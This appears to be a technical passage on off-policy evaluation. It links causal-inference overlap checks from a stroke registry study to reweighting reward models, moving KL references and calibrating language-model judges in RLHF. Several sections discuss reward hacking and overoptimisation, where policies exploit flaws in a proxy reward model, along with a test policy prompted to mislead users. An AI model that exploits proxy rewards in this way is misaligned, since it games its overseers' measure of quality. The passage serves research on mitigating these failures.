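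Clipping the log-ratio affects the responses on which the policy has moved furthest, so it can further reduce the KL penalty for shifting probability toward responses with very large errors. In the example with 1 percent of responses above an error of 1,000, those responses have a log-ratio of 16. Clipping it at 10 cuts the measured KL from 0.15 to 0.09 nats, while the average error still rises by about 15.

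## A stroke registry: overlap checks from causal inference

Medical researchers often want to know how patients would do under a new treatment policy, but have only records of what doctors did. Judging a language model from an older model's responses is the same kind of problem. The older model, like the doctors, is the behavior policy that produced the data. Trying an untested policy on patients is dangerous, so statisticians have developed ways to check whether old records are enough to evaluate it.

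### A learned policy for stroke patients

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national treatment guidelines changed in 2018. Rhee trained policies that make two decisions per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Each time, the policy receives 421 facts about the patient, such as laboratory values and stroke severity, and chooses one of six drug treatments. The reward depends mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (dead).

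Training used only the records, so no patient received treatment from the learned policy. To estimate how well it would have done, one can weight each patient's reward by the policy's probability of choosing that patient's treatments divided by the doctors' probability. These weights had an ESS of only 93.6, or 0.21 percent of the patients, and the largest was about 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee attributes this mainly to anticoagulants without a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug). Doctors prescribed this treatment to 2.5 percent of patients, but the learned policy recommended it far more often for patients with an irregular heartbeat.

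The policy still agreed with the doctors on 62 percent of acute-phase decisions and 71 percent of discharge decisions. The ESS is low because a few patients have weights too large to be believable. Doctors don't write down the probability of prescribing a drug, so Rhee had to estimate it from the records. The learned policy's probability is at most 1, so a weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴ over two decisions implies that the doctors' actual choices had an estimated probability of at most about one in 31 million per decision. A registry of 44,894 patients can't establish a probability that small.

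The weights also seem to fail the simplest check, that they average about 1. An ESS of 93.6 is possible only if the weights add up to at least 9.7 times the largest one (the square root of 93.6). If the ESS and the largest weight describe the same set of weights, the average is at least 2 × 10¹¹. The estimated probabilities must then be badly wrong for some patients, which makes even the figure of 93.6 usable patients unreliable.

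### The 10 percent rule

Rhee rejects the weighted estimate because its ESS is below 10 percent of the sample size. Rhee calls 10 percent a commonly recommended threshold and credits it to Kang and Schafer (2008), *Demystifying Double Robustness*, but that article contains no such threshold and does not discuss the ESS. Its nearest rule of thumb is that confidence intervals start to fail when the bias exceeds about 40 percent of the estimate's standard deviation.

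A fixed percentage is a poor criterion anyway, because precision depends on the number of effective samples rather than their share. Best-of-20 sampling has an ESS of 9.75 percent and would fail the test even with a million old responses, though these would be as informative as 97,500 new ones. The number needed also depends on the size of the effect. Disability in the registry has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the first improvement that Rhee estimated was equivalent to about 0.04 points. For that improvement to be twice its standard error, the ESS would have to be about 6,700, or 15 percent of the patients, so even a 10 percent threshold would have been too low.

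Kang and Schafer tested what happens when the estimated probabilities are wrong. They simulated a survey in which half the people did not respond and the true average was 210. With the correct model of who responds, the typical error of the weighted average fell from 3.9 to 1.8 as the sample grew from 200 to 1,000. With a plausible but wrong model, it rose from 8.4 to 12.1, because larger samples contained more extreme weights. Doubly robust estimates, which use two models, did not reliably help when both were slightly wrong. In that case, with 1,000 people, one such estimate had a typical error of 157, compared with 1.7 for predicting the missing answers.

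### How the improvement disappeared

Rhee ruled out weights and relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead. This method trains a model to predict the reward that would follow each treatment if the learned policy made all later decisions, then averages the predictions. It resembles the plug-in estimate for best-of-n, which also has no correction from weighted data. The table shows the estimated improvement over the doctors. A difference of 0.01 corresponds to 0.06 points of disability, and Rhee considers one full point the smallest clinically meaningful difference.

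| Reward | Estimated improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus its predicted value | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Same, with the penalty also minus its predicted value | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year disability minus its predicted value | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

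The predicted values come from a model that uses only information from before treatment. Rhee attributes the drop to sicker patients receiving different treatments and also having worse outcomes, so that differences in severity were counted as benefits of the policy. The +0.0101 result had also passed a sensitivity check for unrecorded factors, but this problem came from severity, which the registry recorded.

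In a correct evaluation, subtracting the predictions would not change the comparison between two fixed policies, because both would treat the same patients and both averages would fall equally. (Reinforcement learning for language models relies on the same fact when it subtracts a prompt's average reward to compute advantages.) The drop therefore suggests that much of the original improvement was prediction error. But Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward, so part of the drop may reflect a change of policy. The final estimate also doesn't rule out a small improvement, since the study could not reliably detect one below about 0.006.

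Poor overlap removed a way of detecting the false improvement, though it did not directly produce it. Rhee's doubly robust estimate, with weights capped at 10, differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the false improvement. After the adjustment for severity, the difference was 0.007. That was within Rhee's tolerance of 0.02 but still twice the estimated improvement of 0.0033, so the agreement does little to show whether the improvement was real.

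### Propensity scores and trimming

Causal inference has tools for identifying which patients the records are informative about. The basic one is the propensity score, e, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment. To estimate what would happen if everyone received it, a researcher weights each treated patient by 1/e. This requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. In practice, neither chance can be tiny. In the stroke registry, doctors prescribed statins to 90 percent of patients, and only 22 percent had a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9.

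Trimming drops patients whose scores are too close to 0 or 1. The usual rule comes from Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, who recommend dropping everyone with a score outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. An earlier version, *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), derives the rule by minimizing variance. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, a patient with score e contributes to the variance in proportion to

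k = 1/(e(1 − e)).

Let q be the share of patients that a researcher keeps and S the sum of their contributions divided by the full sample size. The variance of the estimated treatment effect is then proportional to S/q². Adding a small share dq of patients who each contribute k increases S by k·dq, which lowers the variance only if k is less than 2S/q, or twice the average contribution of the patients already kept. The exact cutoff depends on the distribution of scores, but for the distributions that Crump and colleagues tried, keeping patients with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a variance within 4 percent of the lowest possible.

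Trimming changes the estimate from the average effect on all patients to the average effect on those who remain. Crump and colleagues acknowledge this in their title and recommend reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the original. In their example, a study of a job-training program, the optimal cutoff kept only 312 of 2,675 people. Whether the estimated effect on earnings was positive or negative depended on the subgroup, although all the estimates were imprecise.

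The stroke study has a similar ambiguity. Rhee estimated a benefit from statins of 0.0088 after adjusting for severity, using a method that compares treated and untreated patients directly. Restricting the analysis to the 9,900 patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the estimate to 0.0029. The larger figure may have come partly from extrapolation, or statins may help the remaining patients less. Trimming can't distinguish the two explanations. Kang and Schafer also advise against removing people with large weights, because those people most resemble the ones whose outcomes are missing.

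### Overlap weighting

In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) replace a cutoff with weights, giving each patient a weight equal to the probability of receiving the other treatment. This is 1 − e for treated patients and e for untreated patients, where e is the propensity score. No weight can exceed 1, and if outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, no other weighting of this general kind gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples. The estimate applies to a population in which each kind of patient counts in proportion to e(1 − e), so patients with scores near 0.5 count the most.

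Suppose half the patients have a propensity score of 0.5 and the other half a score of 0.01. The treatment improves the outcome by 1 for the first half and worsens it by 1 for the second.

| Method | Relative variance | Share with score 0.5 | Share with score 0.01 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients equally | 52.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Trimming | 8.0 | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Overlap weighting | 7.7 | 96% | 4% | +0.92 |

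Each of the three averages is correct for a different population. A hospital that read +0.92 as the effect on its typical patient would conclude that treating everyone helps, when treating everyone has no effect on average. Li and colleagues consider the overlap population of substantial clinical or policy interest in its own right, because it represents the patients among whom both treatments are currently common. Evidence about these patients can help doctors where practice is divided.

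### The same rules for two language models

Neither Crump and colleagues nor Li and colleagues consider language models, so the following translation is an extension of their rules rather than something they propose. Mix equal numbers of responses from an old policy and the current one. If a response has importance weight w, the chance that it came from the current policy is

e = w/(1 + w).

This is a propensity score, with the response in place of the patient's characteristics and the policy that generated it in place of the treatment. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a weight of 1/9 and a score of 0.9 to a weight of 9, so the trimming rule keeps responses with weights between 1/9 and 9. Overlap weighting gives each old response a weight of w/(1 + w) instead of w.

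In the three-response example, with importance weights of 0.4, 0.75 and 5, the scores are 0.29, 0.43 and 0.83. Trimming keeps all three responses. Overlap weighting raises the ESS of a hundred old responses from about 36 to 86, but the estimated average reward converges to 0.78, between the true averages of 0.7 for the starting policy and 1.2 for the current one. The estimate is precise, but it is for a blend of the two policies that nobody intends to use.

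Trimming can do even more damage. It keeps 99 percent of the responses that best-of-4 would return, but only 3.4 percent of those from best-of-256. The kept best-of-256 responses lie between roughly the 97th and 99th score percentiles, and nearly all the discarded ones score higher. Evaluating only the kept responses would leave out almost everything that makes best-of-256 different.

An evaluator could instead drop whole prompts on which the two policies differ too much. The result is easier to interpret because it measures how well the current policy answers the remaining prompts. But training changed the model most on the dropped prompts, so the result may not hold for them.

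Small changes in token probabilities can take a long response to the limit of the allowed range. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so a 1,000-token response reaches the limit when its log-ratio averages 0.0022 per token, for example if the current policy makes each token 0.22 percent more probable. Random differences can be larger because they partly cancel. If the log-ratios vary independently around a mean near zero, a standard deviation of about 0.07 per token gives the whole response's log weight a standard deviation of 2.2.

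### Overlap with many covariates

Medical researchers face a similar problem as they record more facts about each patient. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding covariates usually makes it more plausible that the researcher has accounted for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, but it also makes treatment more predictable, which reduces overlap.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed how restrictive this is in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They study strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between some η and 1 − η. If the treated and untreated groups are equally large and η is 0.1, their results imply that the KL divergence between the groups is at most 1.76 nats and the chi-squared divergence at most 7.1. The ESS is therefore at least 12 percent of the sample. These limits don't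 depend on the number of covariates.

Their main theorem turns the chi-squared limit into a limit on the difference between the groups' averages, using the same inequality that bounded the average reward error. For p uncorrelated covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference is at most 2.67/√p. That is 0.84 with 10 covariates, 0.13 with 421 (the number of features available to the stroke policy) and 0.03 with 10,000. The limit is looser when covariates are strongly correlated, as many medical measurements are. The theorem shows that strict overlap with many covariates requires the groups to be nearly identical on most of them, which real treatment groups rarely are, but it doesn't prove that overlap fails.

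The KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given everything before it. D'Amour and colleagues use this fact for covariates, but it also holds for tokens. To stay below 1.76 nats in total, a policy that writes 1,000-token responses can drift by at most about 0.0018 nats per token on average. For 10,000-token responses, the limit is about 0.00018.

Longer responses don't reduce overlap if the propensity score depends only on a simple summary of the covariates and there is overlap in that summary. For example, the importance weight in best-of-n depends only on a response's score percentile, so the ESS of best-of-4 is the same whether responses have ten tokens or ten thousand. But reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of individual tokens, and these changes don't necessarily reduce to such a summary.

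D'Amour and colleagues also show that if strict overlap holds with η = 0.1, no classifier can identify a patient's group with more than 90 percent accuracy. The same applies to a classifier that predicts which policy produced a response, so accuracy above 90 percent would show that some weights lie outside the range from 1/9 to 9. High accuracy also limits the share that can remain after trimming, which is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. For best-of-256 and its starting policy, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 1.3 percent, so at most 13 percent of the mixture can remain. The actual share is 2.6 percent.

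### The curse of horizon

Reinforcement learning researchers call the same problem the curse of horizon, a name from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018). The weight of a sequence of actions is a product of ratios, so its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights often reduces the variance but generally doesn't remove the exponential growth.

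Their example is a ring of states on which the old policy usually moves clockwise and the new policy usually moves counterclockwise. If each moves in its preferred direction 60 percent of the time, the ESS for one step is 86 percent of the sample. For 100-step sequences, ten million records have an ESS of about 2.

Liu and colleagues avoid the product by weighting each state by how often one policy visits it relative to the other, then multiplying by the ratio for a single action. Both policies visit every position on the ring equally often, so only the single ratio remains and the ESS stays at 86 percent. This doesn't help much with text, because a language model's state is everything written so far, and how often one policy reaches a given passage relative to the other is the product of all its token ratios. Another common remedy weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point,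 but this makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end of the response.

Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) addresses whether a better estimator could escape the problem, and proves a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators. The idea is easiest to see with a single reward for each response. Suppose that repeated labels of the same response vary with standard deviation σ, and that an evaluator assumes nothing about how the rewards of different responses are related. The variance of an unbiased estimate from m old responses is then at least

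σ² × (average squared weight)/m.

If the log weights are normally distributed and each token adds 0.005 nats of KL divergence, the average squared weight is about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens and 485 million for 2,000.

Allowing some bias can reduce an estimator's variance. A reward predictor does this because it relies on the assumption that similar responses earn similar rewards, and fitted Q-evaluation relies on a similar assumption about patients. The danger is that an estimate can become precise enough to look significant while its bias stays hidden, as happened in Rhee's study.

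### Differences between doctors and language models

Evaluators can record the probability of every token a language model writes, so they don't have to estimate the old policy's probabilities. That kind of estimation probably caused the registry's impossible weights. The sampling and training software still produce slightly different probabilities, but this is a different problem from having to guess why a doctor chose a drug.

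Hidden confounding is also usually absent from a language model's logs. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something they noticed at the bedside but didn't record, which may also affect the patient's recovery. A language model's response depends only on the text it receives, the text it has already written and random sampling. If the log contains all of that text, no hidden factor can influence both the response and, separately, the reward. Confounding can return if the log omits part of the input, such as a tool's output, or if people decide which responses to label after seeing them.

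Evaluators can also ask a language model the same question many times, whereas a hospital can treat each stroke only once. A group of responses to one prompt shows how hard the prompt is, so evaluators don't need a model of prognosis like the one Rhee used to adjust for severity. When overlap is poor, they can sample new responses from the current policy without putting anyone at risk, while a hospital can test a new policy only on real patients. New human labels still cost money, though.

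The main disadvantage of language models is that their actions are long. Rhee's policy made two decisions with six options each, so only 36 treatment sequences were possible. A 1,000-token response involves 1,000 decisions, each with tens of thousands of possible tokens. Knowing every probability exactly makes the weights correct but doesn't reduce their variance.

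## Reweighting the reward model's training data

Importance weights can correct both averages and reward models. A developer with only comparisons from the starting policy can refit the reward model on them, giving more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be more likely to generate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama developed this method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it beat standard reinforcement learning in all six of their main language experiments. But the weights in those experiments were nearly equal, so they probably contributed little to the improvement. Most of the gain seems to have come from another part of the procedure, which resets the KL penalty's reference policy to the latest policy.

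### A reward model that is too simple

In the three-response example, a careful judge scores A (short and correct) 1, B (vague) 0 and C (long and false) −1. Suppose the reward model can score only the amount of detail, at θ per unit. B has none, A has one unit and C has two, so their scores are 0, θ and 2θ. No value of θ ranks all three correctly, because the best response has a middling amount of detail. The fitted θ is therefore a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

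| Pair | People prefer the more detailed response | Frequency, starting policy | Frequency, current policy | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 12% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B and C | 27% | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 |

The remaining pairs contain two identical responses, so they carry no information. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, the best θ is about 0.08, so the reward model scores detail slightly higher and pushes the policy toward C. With unlimited comparisons from the current policy, the best θ is about −0.53. More labels on the starting policy's responses would only make the estimate of 0.08 more precise.

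Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The inputs change, the rule that turns inputs into labels stays the same, and the model can't represent that rule. If the reward model could match people's preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both policies, and weighting would only add noise. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches people's preferences on every response. That is plausible, but a network with a billion parameters may be wrong about rare responses because it was trained on too few of them, and reweighting can't supply the missing comparisons.

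### The weighted loss and its error bound

The corrected loss is the average over the old pairs of

w(y₁) × w(y₂) × (−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

where w is a response's importance weight. A pair needs the product of two weights because both of its responses came from the starting policy. The probability of the prompt and the labeler's choice cancel, since neither depends on the policy. In the example, a pair of A and C has a weight of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which turns its frequency of 0.10 into 0.20. The weighted fit therefore gives θ = −0.53 from old comparisons alone.

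With a finite number of comparisons, N, the refitted reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W·ℛ + W·C·√(2·log(2/δ)/N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here W is the largest weight of any pair, C is the largest loss on any pair, and ℛ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well reward models of this type can fit random labels. ℛ shrinks as N grows, so the bound goes to zero with enough data, which is what an unweighted fit can't achieve.

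Reweighting multiplies the second term by W, so keeping that term constant requires N to grow with the square of W. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the language experiments and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.5 percent of C when W is 1. Once W passes about 190, the term exceeds C and the bound is uninformative. Pairs of long responses can easily have weights above 190, because their token ratios multiply.

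Even a perfect weighted fit is accurate only near the current policy. With θ = −0.53, the reward model correctly ranks C last, but it scores B above A. If the policy then stops writing C, only pairs of A and B keep any weight, the best θ becomes 1, and C gets the highest score again. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama acknowledge that their correction doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

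### The procedure and its results

In principle, the reward model needs a new fit after every policy update. That would cost too much, so the method works in rounds:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses.
2. Compute the probability of every labeled response under the latest and the starting policy, and refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
3. Reset the value function, the network that predicts average reward so that PPO can compute advantages. Reset the optimizer's stored state too.
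4. Make the latest policy the new KL reference, and repeat.

The first round uses the ordinary reward model, so a run of two rounds includes one refit. The method needs no new labels or responses, but it does need the probabilities from the policy that generated the labeled responses, so it can't be used with datasets of unknown origin. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for plain PPO.

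Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, both to label the comparisons and to measure how often the trained policy's output beat a reference response from the dataset.

| Task and model | Before training | DPO | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
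| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9-billion-parameter runs used GRPO, which computes advantages from the mean reward of a group of responses, instead of PPO. Only the first row averages several runs, using three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for PPO and the new method. Its gain of 10.7 points is therefore well established, but the gains of 3 or 4 points on chat could be noise. With a single seed, two further rounds raised the win rate on Pythia 1B from 71.7 to 74.9 percent, with almost no improvement in the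 last round.

In another test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0 percent for PPO to 62.9 percent after two rounds and 70.4 percent after three. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular gold model, although no humans judged the results.

### Weights that are almost equal

Raw weights would leave few usable comparisons, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama flattened them by raising each one to the power 0.001. A log weight of 100 becomes 0.1, a factor of about 1.1. They also used a mixture of 90 percent old policy and 10 percent current policy as the ratio's denominator, instead of the old policy alone. This caps the ratio at 10 before flattening and at about 1.002 afterward. A pair with a log weight of −100 still gets a weight of about 0.9. In the three-response example, flattening alone would leave θ at 0.084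 instead of 0.085, and the reward model would still favor detail.

They argue that flattening accepts some bias in return for less variance, a worthwhile trade when data are limited. They also compare the power 0.001 to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in their 106-token chat responses, but that mean corresponds to a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, roughly nine times the power they used.

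They also tried larger powers, without the mixture and with one run each. At powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for PPO. At 0.03, a log weight of 100 becomes a factor of 20, so these runs span weights from nearly equal to very unequal, yet the win rates show no trend. The simpler explanation is that the weights hardly mattered, though lower bias and higher variance might have cancelled out.

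An ablation on Pythia 1B, also with one seed, points the same way:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Compared with moving the reference alone, the full method adds 1.1 points after two rounds and 4.2 after three. Scores in the main experiment vary too much between seeds for single runs to establish a difference of that size.

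Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama attribute the remaining gain to a reward model that is more accurate near the current policy. The ablation can't test this, because it has no run that refits the reward model with equal weights. That refit might also help, because a newly trained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit. No run combined the resets with the moving reference, either. The experiments support the procedure as a whole but provide very little evidence that weighting made it work.

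Better evidence for weighting comes from a toy problem in the same work. The responses were points in a plane, the starting policy was a broad normal distribution, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too simple to fit the bumpy true reward. The weights were not flattened. With the original reward model, the true reward improved and then got worse, but when the reward model was refit with weighted data every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. Weighting can work when the reward model is clearly too simple and the policies overlap well, but policies rarely overlap that much on long responses.

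### Moving the KL reference

A year later, the same three researchers and a fourth returned to the moving reference in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026). They kept the original reward model throughout and moved the reference every 200 updates. On the same summarization task, with the same gold model and number of comparisons, this raised Pythia 1B from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. That is higher than any result with weighted refits, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because the later experiments used GRPO and tuned the penalty coefficient β.

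Tuning also matters for the earlier results. PPO reached only 47.3 percent on Pythia 2.8B, whereas GRPO with a tuned penalty reached 68.5 percent in the later study with a fixed reference and 76.4 percent with a moving one.

In theory, a weaker penalty with a fixed reference should lead to the same policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested a range of smaller fixed values of β and a schedule that reduced β in each stage. The schedule helped, but neither alternative performed as well.

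They attribute the difference to how flat the reward is around the parameters where the policy settles. After each move of the reference, the policy gradient grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and random changes to the policy's parameters lowered the reward by less. The reward model's loss on the policy's own responses, measured with gold labels, also fell. Since the reward model had not changed, the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model scores more accurately.

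The theory behind this assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the proxy scores two nearly identical responses very differently, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward generates many more such pairs than one on a flat region. The proof covers policies that are normally distributed over continuous actions, not policies that generate text, and it doesn't rule out a region where the proxy is flat but wrong.

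Moving the reference doesn't always help. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on summaries, it changed the win rate from 82.5 to 82.0 percent. On chatbot instructions judged by GPT-4.1 nano, it raised the win rate slightly for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 16.9 to 17.4 percent, but lowered it for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 52.8 to 49.2 percent. Penalizing the size of the policy gradient directly, with no KL penalty, did better on these instructions than either a moving or a fixed reference, reaching 59.2 percent with the larger model.

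In the earlier study, refitting the reward model less often worked better, although the theory calls for a refit after every update. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama suspected that the cause was the newly reset value function, which is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. The flatness account suggests that longer rounds may also help by giving the policy time to reach a flat region. In the 2026 experiments, moving the reference less often also improved results.

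### New responses without new labels

Reweighting can't help with responses that the starting policy almost never generated. An alternative is to adapt the reward model using unlabeled samples from the current policy.

One approach uses pseudo-labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested a version that draws ten responses to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four members, the method marks a response from it as preferred to one from another group. On Pythia 1B summaries, its win rate was 57.1 percent, below PPO's 62.9 percent, and it beat PPO in only one of four settings. The three researchers had to write their own implementation, so the original may do better. Still, such labels mostly favor what the policy already writes most often. In the three-response example, the current policy writes C half the time, so the method would usually mark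 that false answer as preferred.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, instead adapt the reward model's internal representation. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic that learns to tell labeled old responses from unlabeled new ones. The network trains to make the two indistinguishable to the critic while still fitting the old comparisons. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution's probability must move to turn it into the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance remains meaningful when the distributions don't overlap. Their bound on the error for new responses is

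error on old responses + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how steeply the reward can change.

DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 percent when the training comparisons were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It was less successful when the new material differed more in substance. When the model was trained on ratings of short argument fragments and tested on full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, while training on labeled essays gave 0.855.

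Wu and Choudhury did not test DIAL on policy drift during training, where there is reason to expect it to work less well. A change of language has little to do with how good an answer is. But when a policy learns to write long false answers, the feature that separates new responses from old ones also makes them bad. A reward model that learns to ignore that feature may stop giving those answers lower scores.

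Unlabeled responses are more clearly useful for controlling the policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) compares DPO, which learns only from stored comparisons, with reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy but keeps the reward model fixed. The paper measures coverage by the largest importance weight of any response. DPO's guarantee requires a bound on this weight for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it can estimate the KL from its own samples and penalize it. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy stays within 2R/β nats of the reference, where β is the KL penalty coefficient.

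The resulting bound on lost reward is proportional to the largest weight times the reward model's root-mean-square error on old responses. A KL limit alone allows enormous weights, so Song and colleagues have to assume that the largest weight within the limit is reasonably small.

In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh unlabeled samples, to DPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate on summaries from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. The new samples kept the policy closer to the reference but added no information about which responses people prefer.

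### Fresh labels from the current policy

Developers can address the problem directly by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. This costs more than any of the methods above, so it matters how often they need to do it.

Results from a deployed chatbot suggest that old labels quickly become less useful for training reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of chat models developed with a new batch of comparisons at each iteration. On later batches, existing reward models matched about 55 to 60 percent of the labels for fixed conversations and 50 to 55 percent for interactive ones, where guessing would match 50 percent. Accuracy on a batch rose once the reward model had trained on it. Policy drift may not explain all of the low accuracy, because users and topics may also have changed and noisy labels limit accuracy.

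Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which a gold model labeled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. This may be partly because the pool was four times as large by the last round. But pooling also improves overlap. If a quarter of the pairs come from a given policy, reweighting the pool to match that policy gives no pair a weight above 4.

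For most of their methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Restarting each round from the supervised model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from that round's overoptimization. Weighted refits and moving references may have the same problem, since both always continue from the latest policy.

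The shortest possible interval is a refit after every batch. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and labels simulated by a larger reward model:

- **Offline:** all comparisons come from the starting policy.
- **Periodic:** after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, the developers retrain the reward model and policy from scratch on all labels so far, then use the new policy to write the next responses.
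- **Online:** both models receive a small update after every batch.
- **Online with exploration:** the reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which guides the choice of responses to label.

The last version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, periodic training improves as the interval shrinks, but repeated retraining takes too much compute, so the online versions update existing models instead. The tenfold reduction in labels doesn't isolate the effect of frequent labeling, because the last version also chose more informative pairs and changed the update rule.

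That change to the rule was necessary because earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, even though their labels were always fresh. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this without a lower learning rate. All the schedules, including the offline baseline, also penalized distance from a running average of the policy's own recent parameters, a continuous version of the moving reference. This penalty therefore can't explain the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but their training set had only 200,000 prompts, with one comparison each.

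## Language-model judges: reward estimates tested on five policies

Developers often use a language model instead of people to rate responses, because it is cheap and can score thousands of answers in minutes. The judge's scores serve as a proxy reward. To evaluate a new policy, a developer can either reweight the scores of an older policy's responses or generate new responses and have the judge score them. Reweighting works only if the two policies overlap, and scoring new responses works only if the judge rates them accurately. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested both approaches on the same data. Reweighting ranked the policies no better than chance, even after its effective sample size had risen above 80 percent. Scoring new responses worked well, except for one policy whose responses the judge badly overrated.

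### Five policies and two judges

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the former name of LMArena. Five policies answered each prompt:

- **Base:** Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. This is the behavior policy.
- **Copy:** the same model and instruction with a different random seed.
- **Reworded:** the same model, told to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improves the user's life.
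- **Larger:** Llama 3.1 405B with the ordinary instruction.
- **Unhelpful:** Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-4.1 nano, the judge, and GPT-5 both scored every response from 0 to 1, using the same instructions. GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much, and its scores served as the gold reward. No people rated the responses, so the test shows whether the cheaper model can predict the more expensive one's scores, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

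The judge's raw scores were too unreliable to use directly, so Landesberg and Narayan calibrated them. They fitted a curve to the two models' scores on a sample of the base policy's responses. The curve converts a judge score into an expected gold score. It can never decrease, and its average over the labeled responses equals their average gold score. A second version also accounts for response length, because language-model judges often favor long answers.

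### Reweighting the base policy's responses

Evaluating a new policy from the base policy's responses requires an importance weight for each response. The table shows the effective sample size (ESS) of these weights as a share of the 4,961 responses, before and after smoothing.

| New policy | Raw ESS | ESS after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26.2% | 99.0% |
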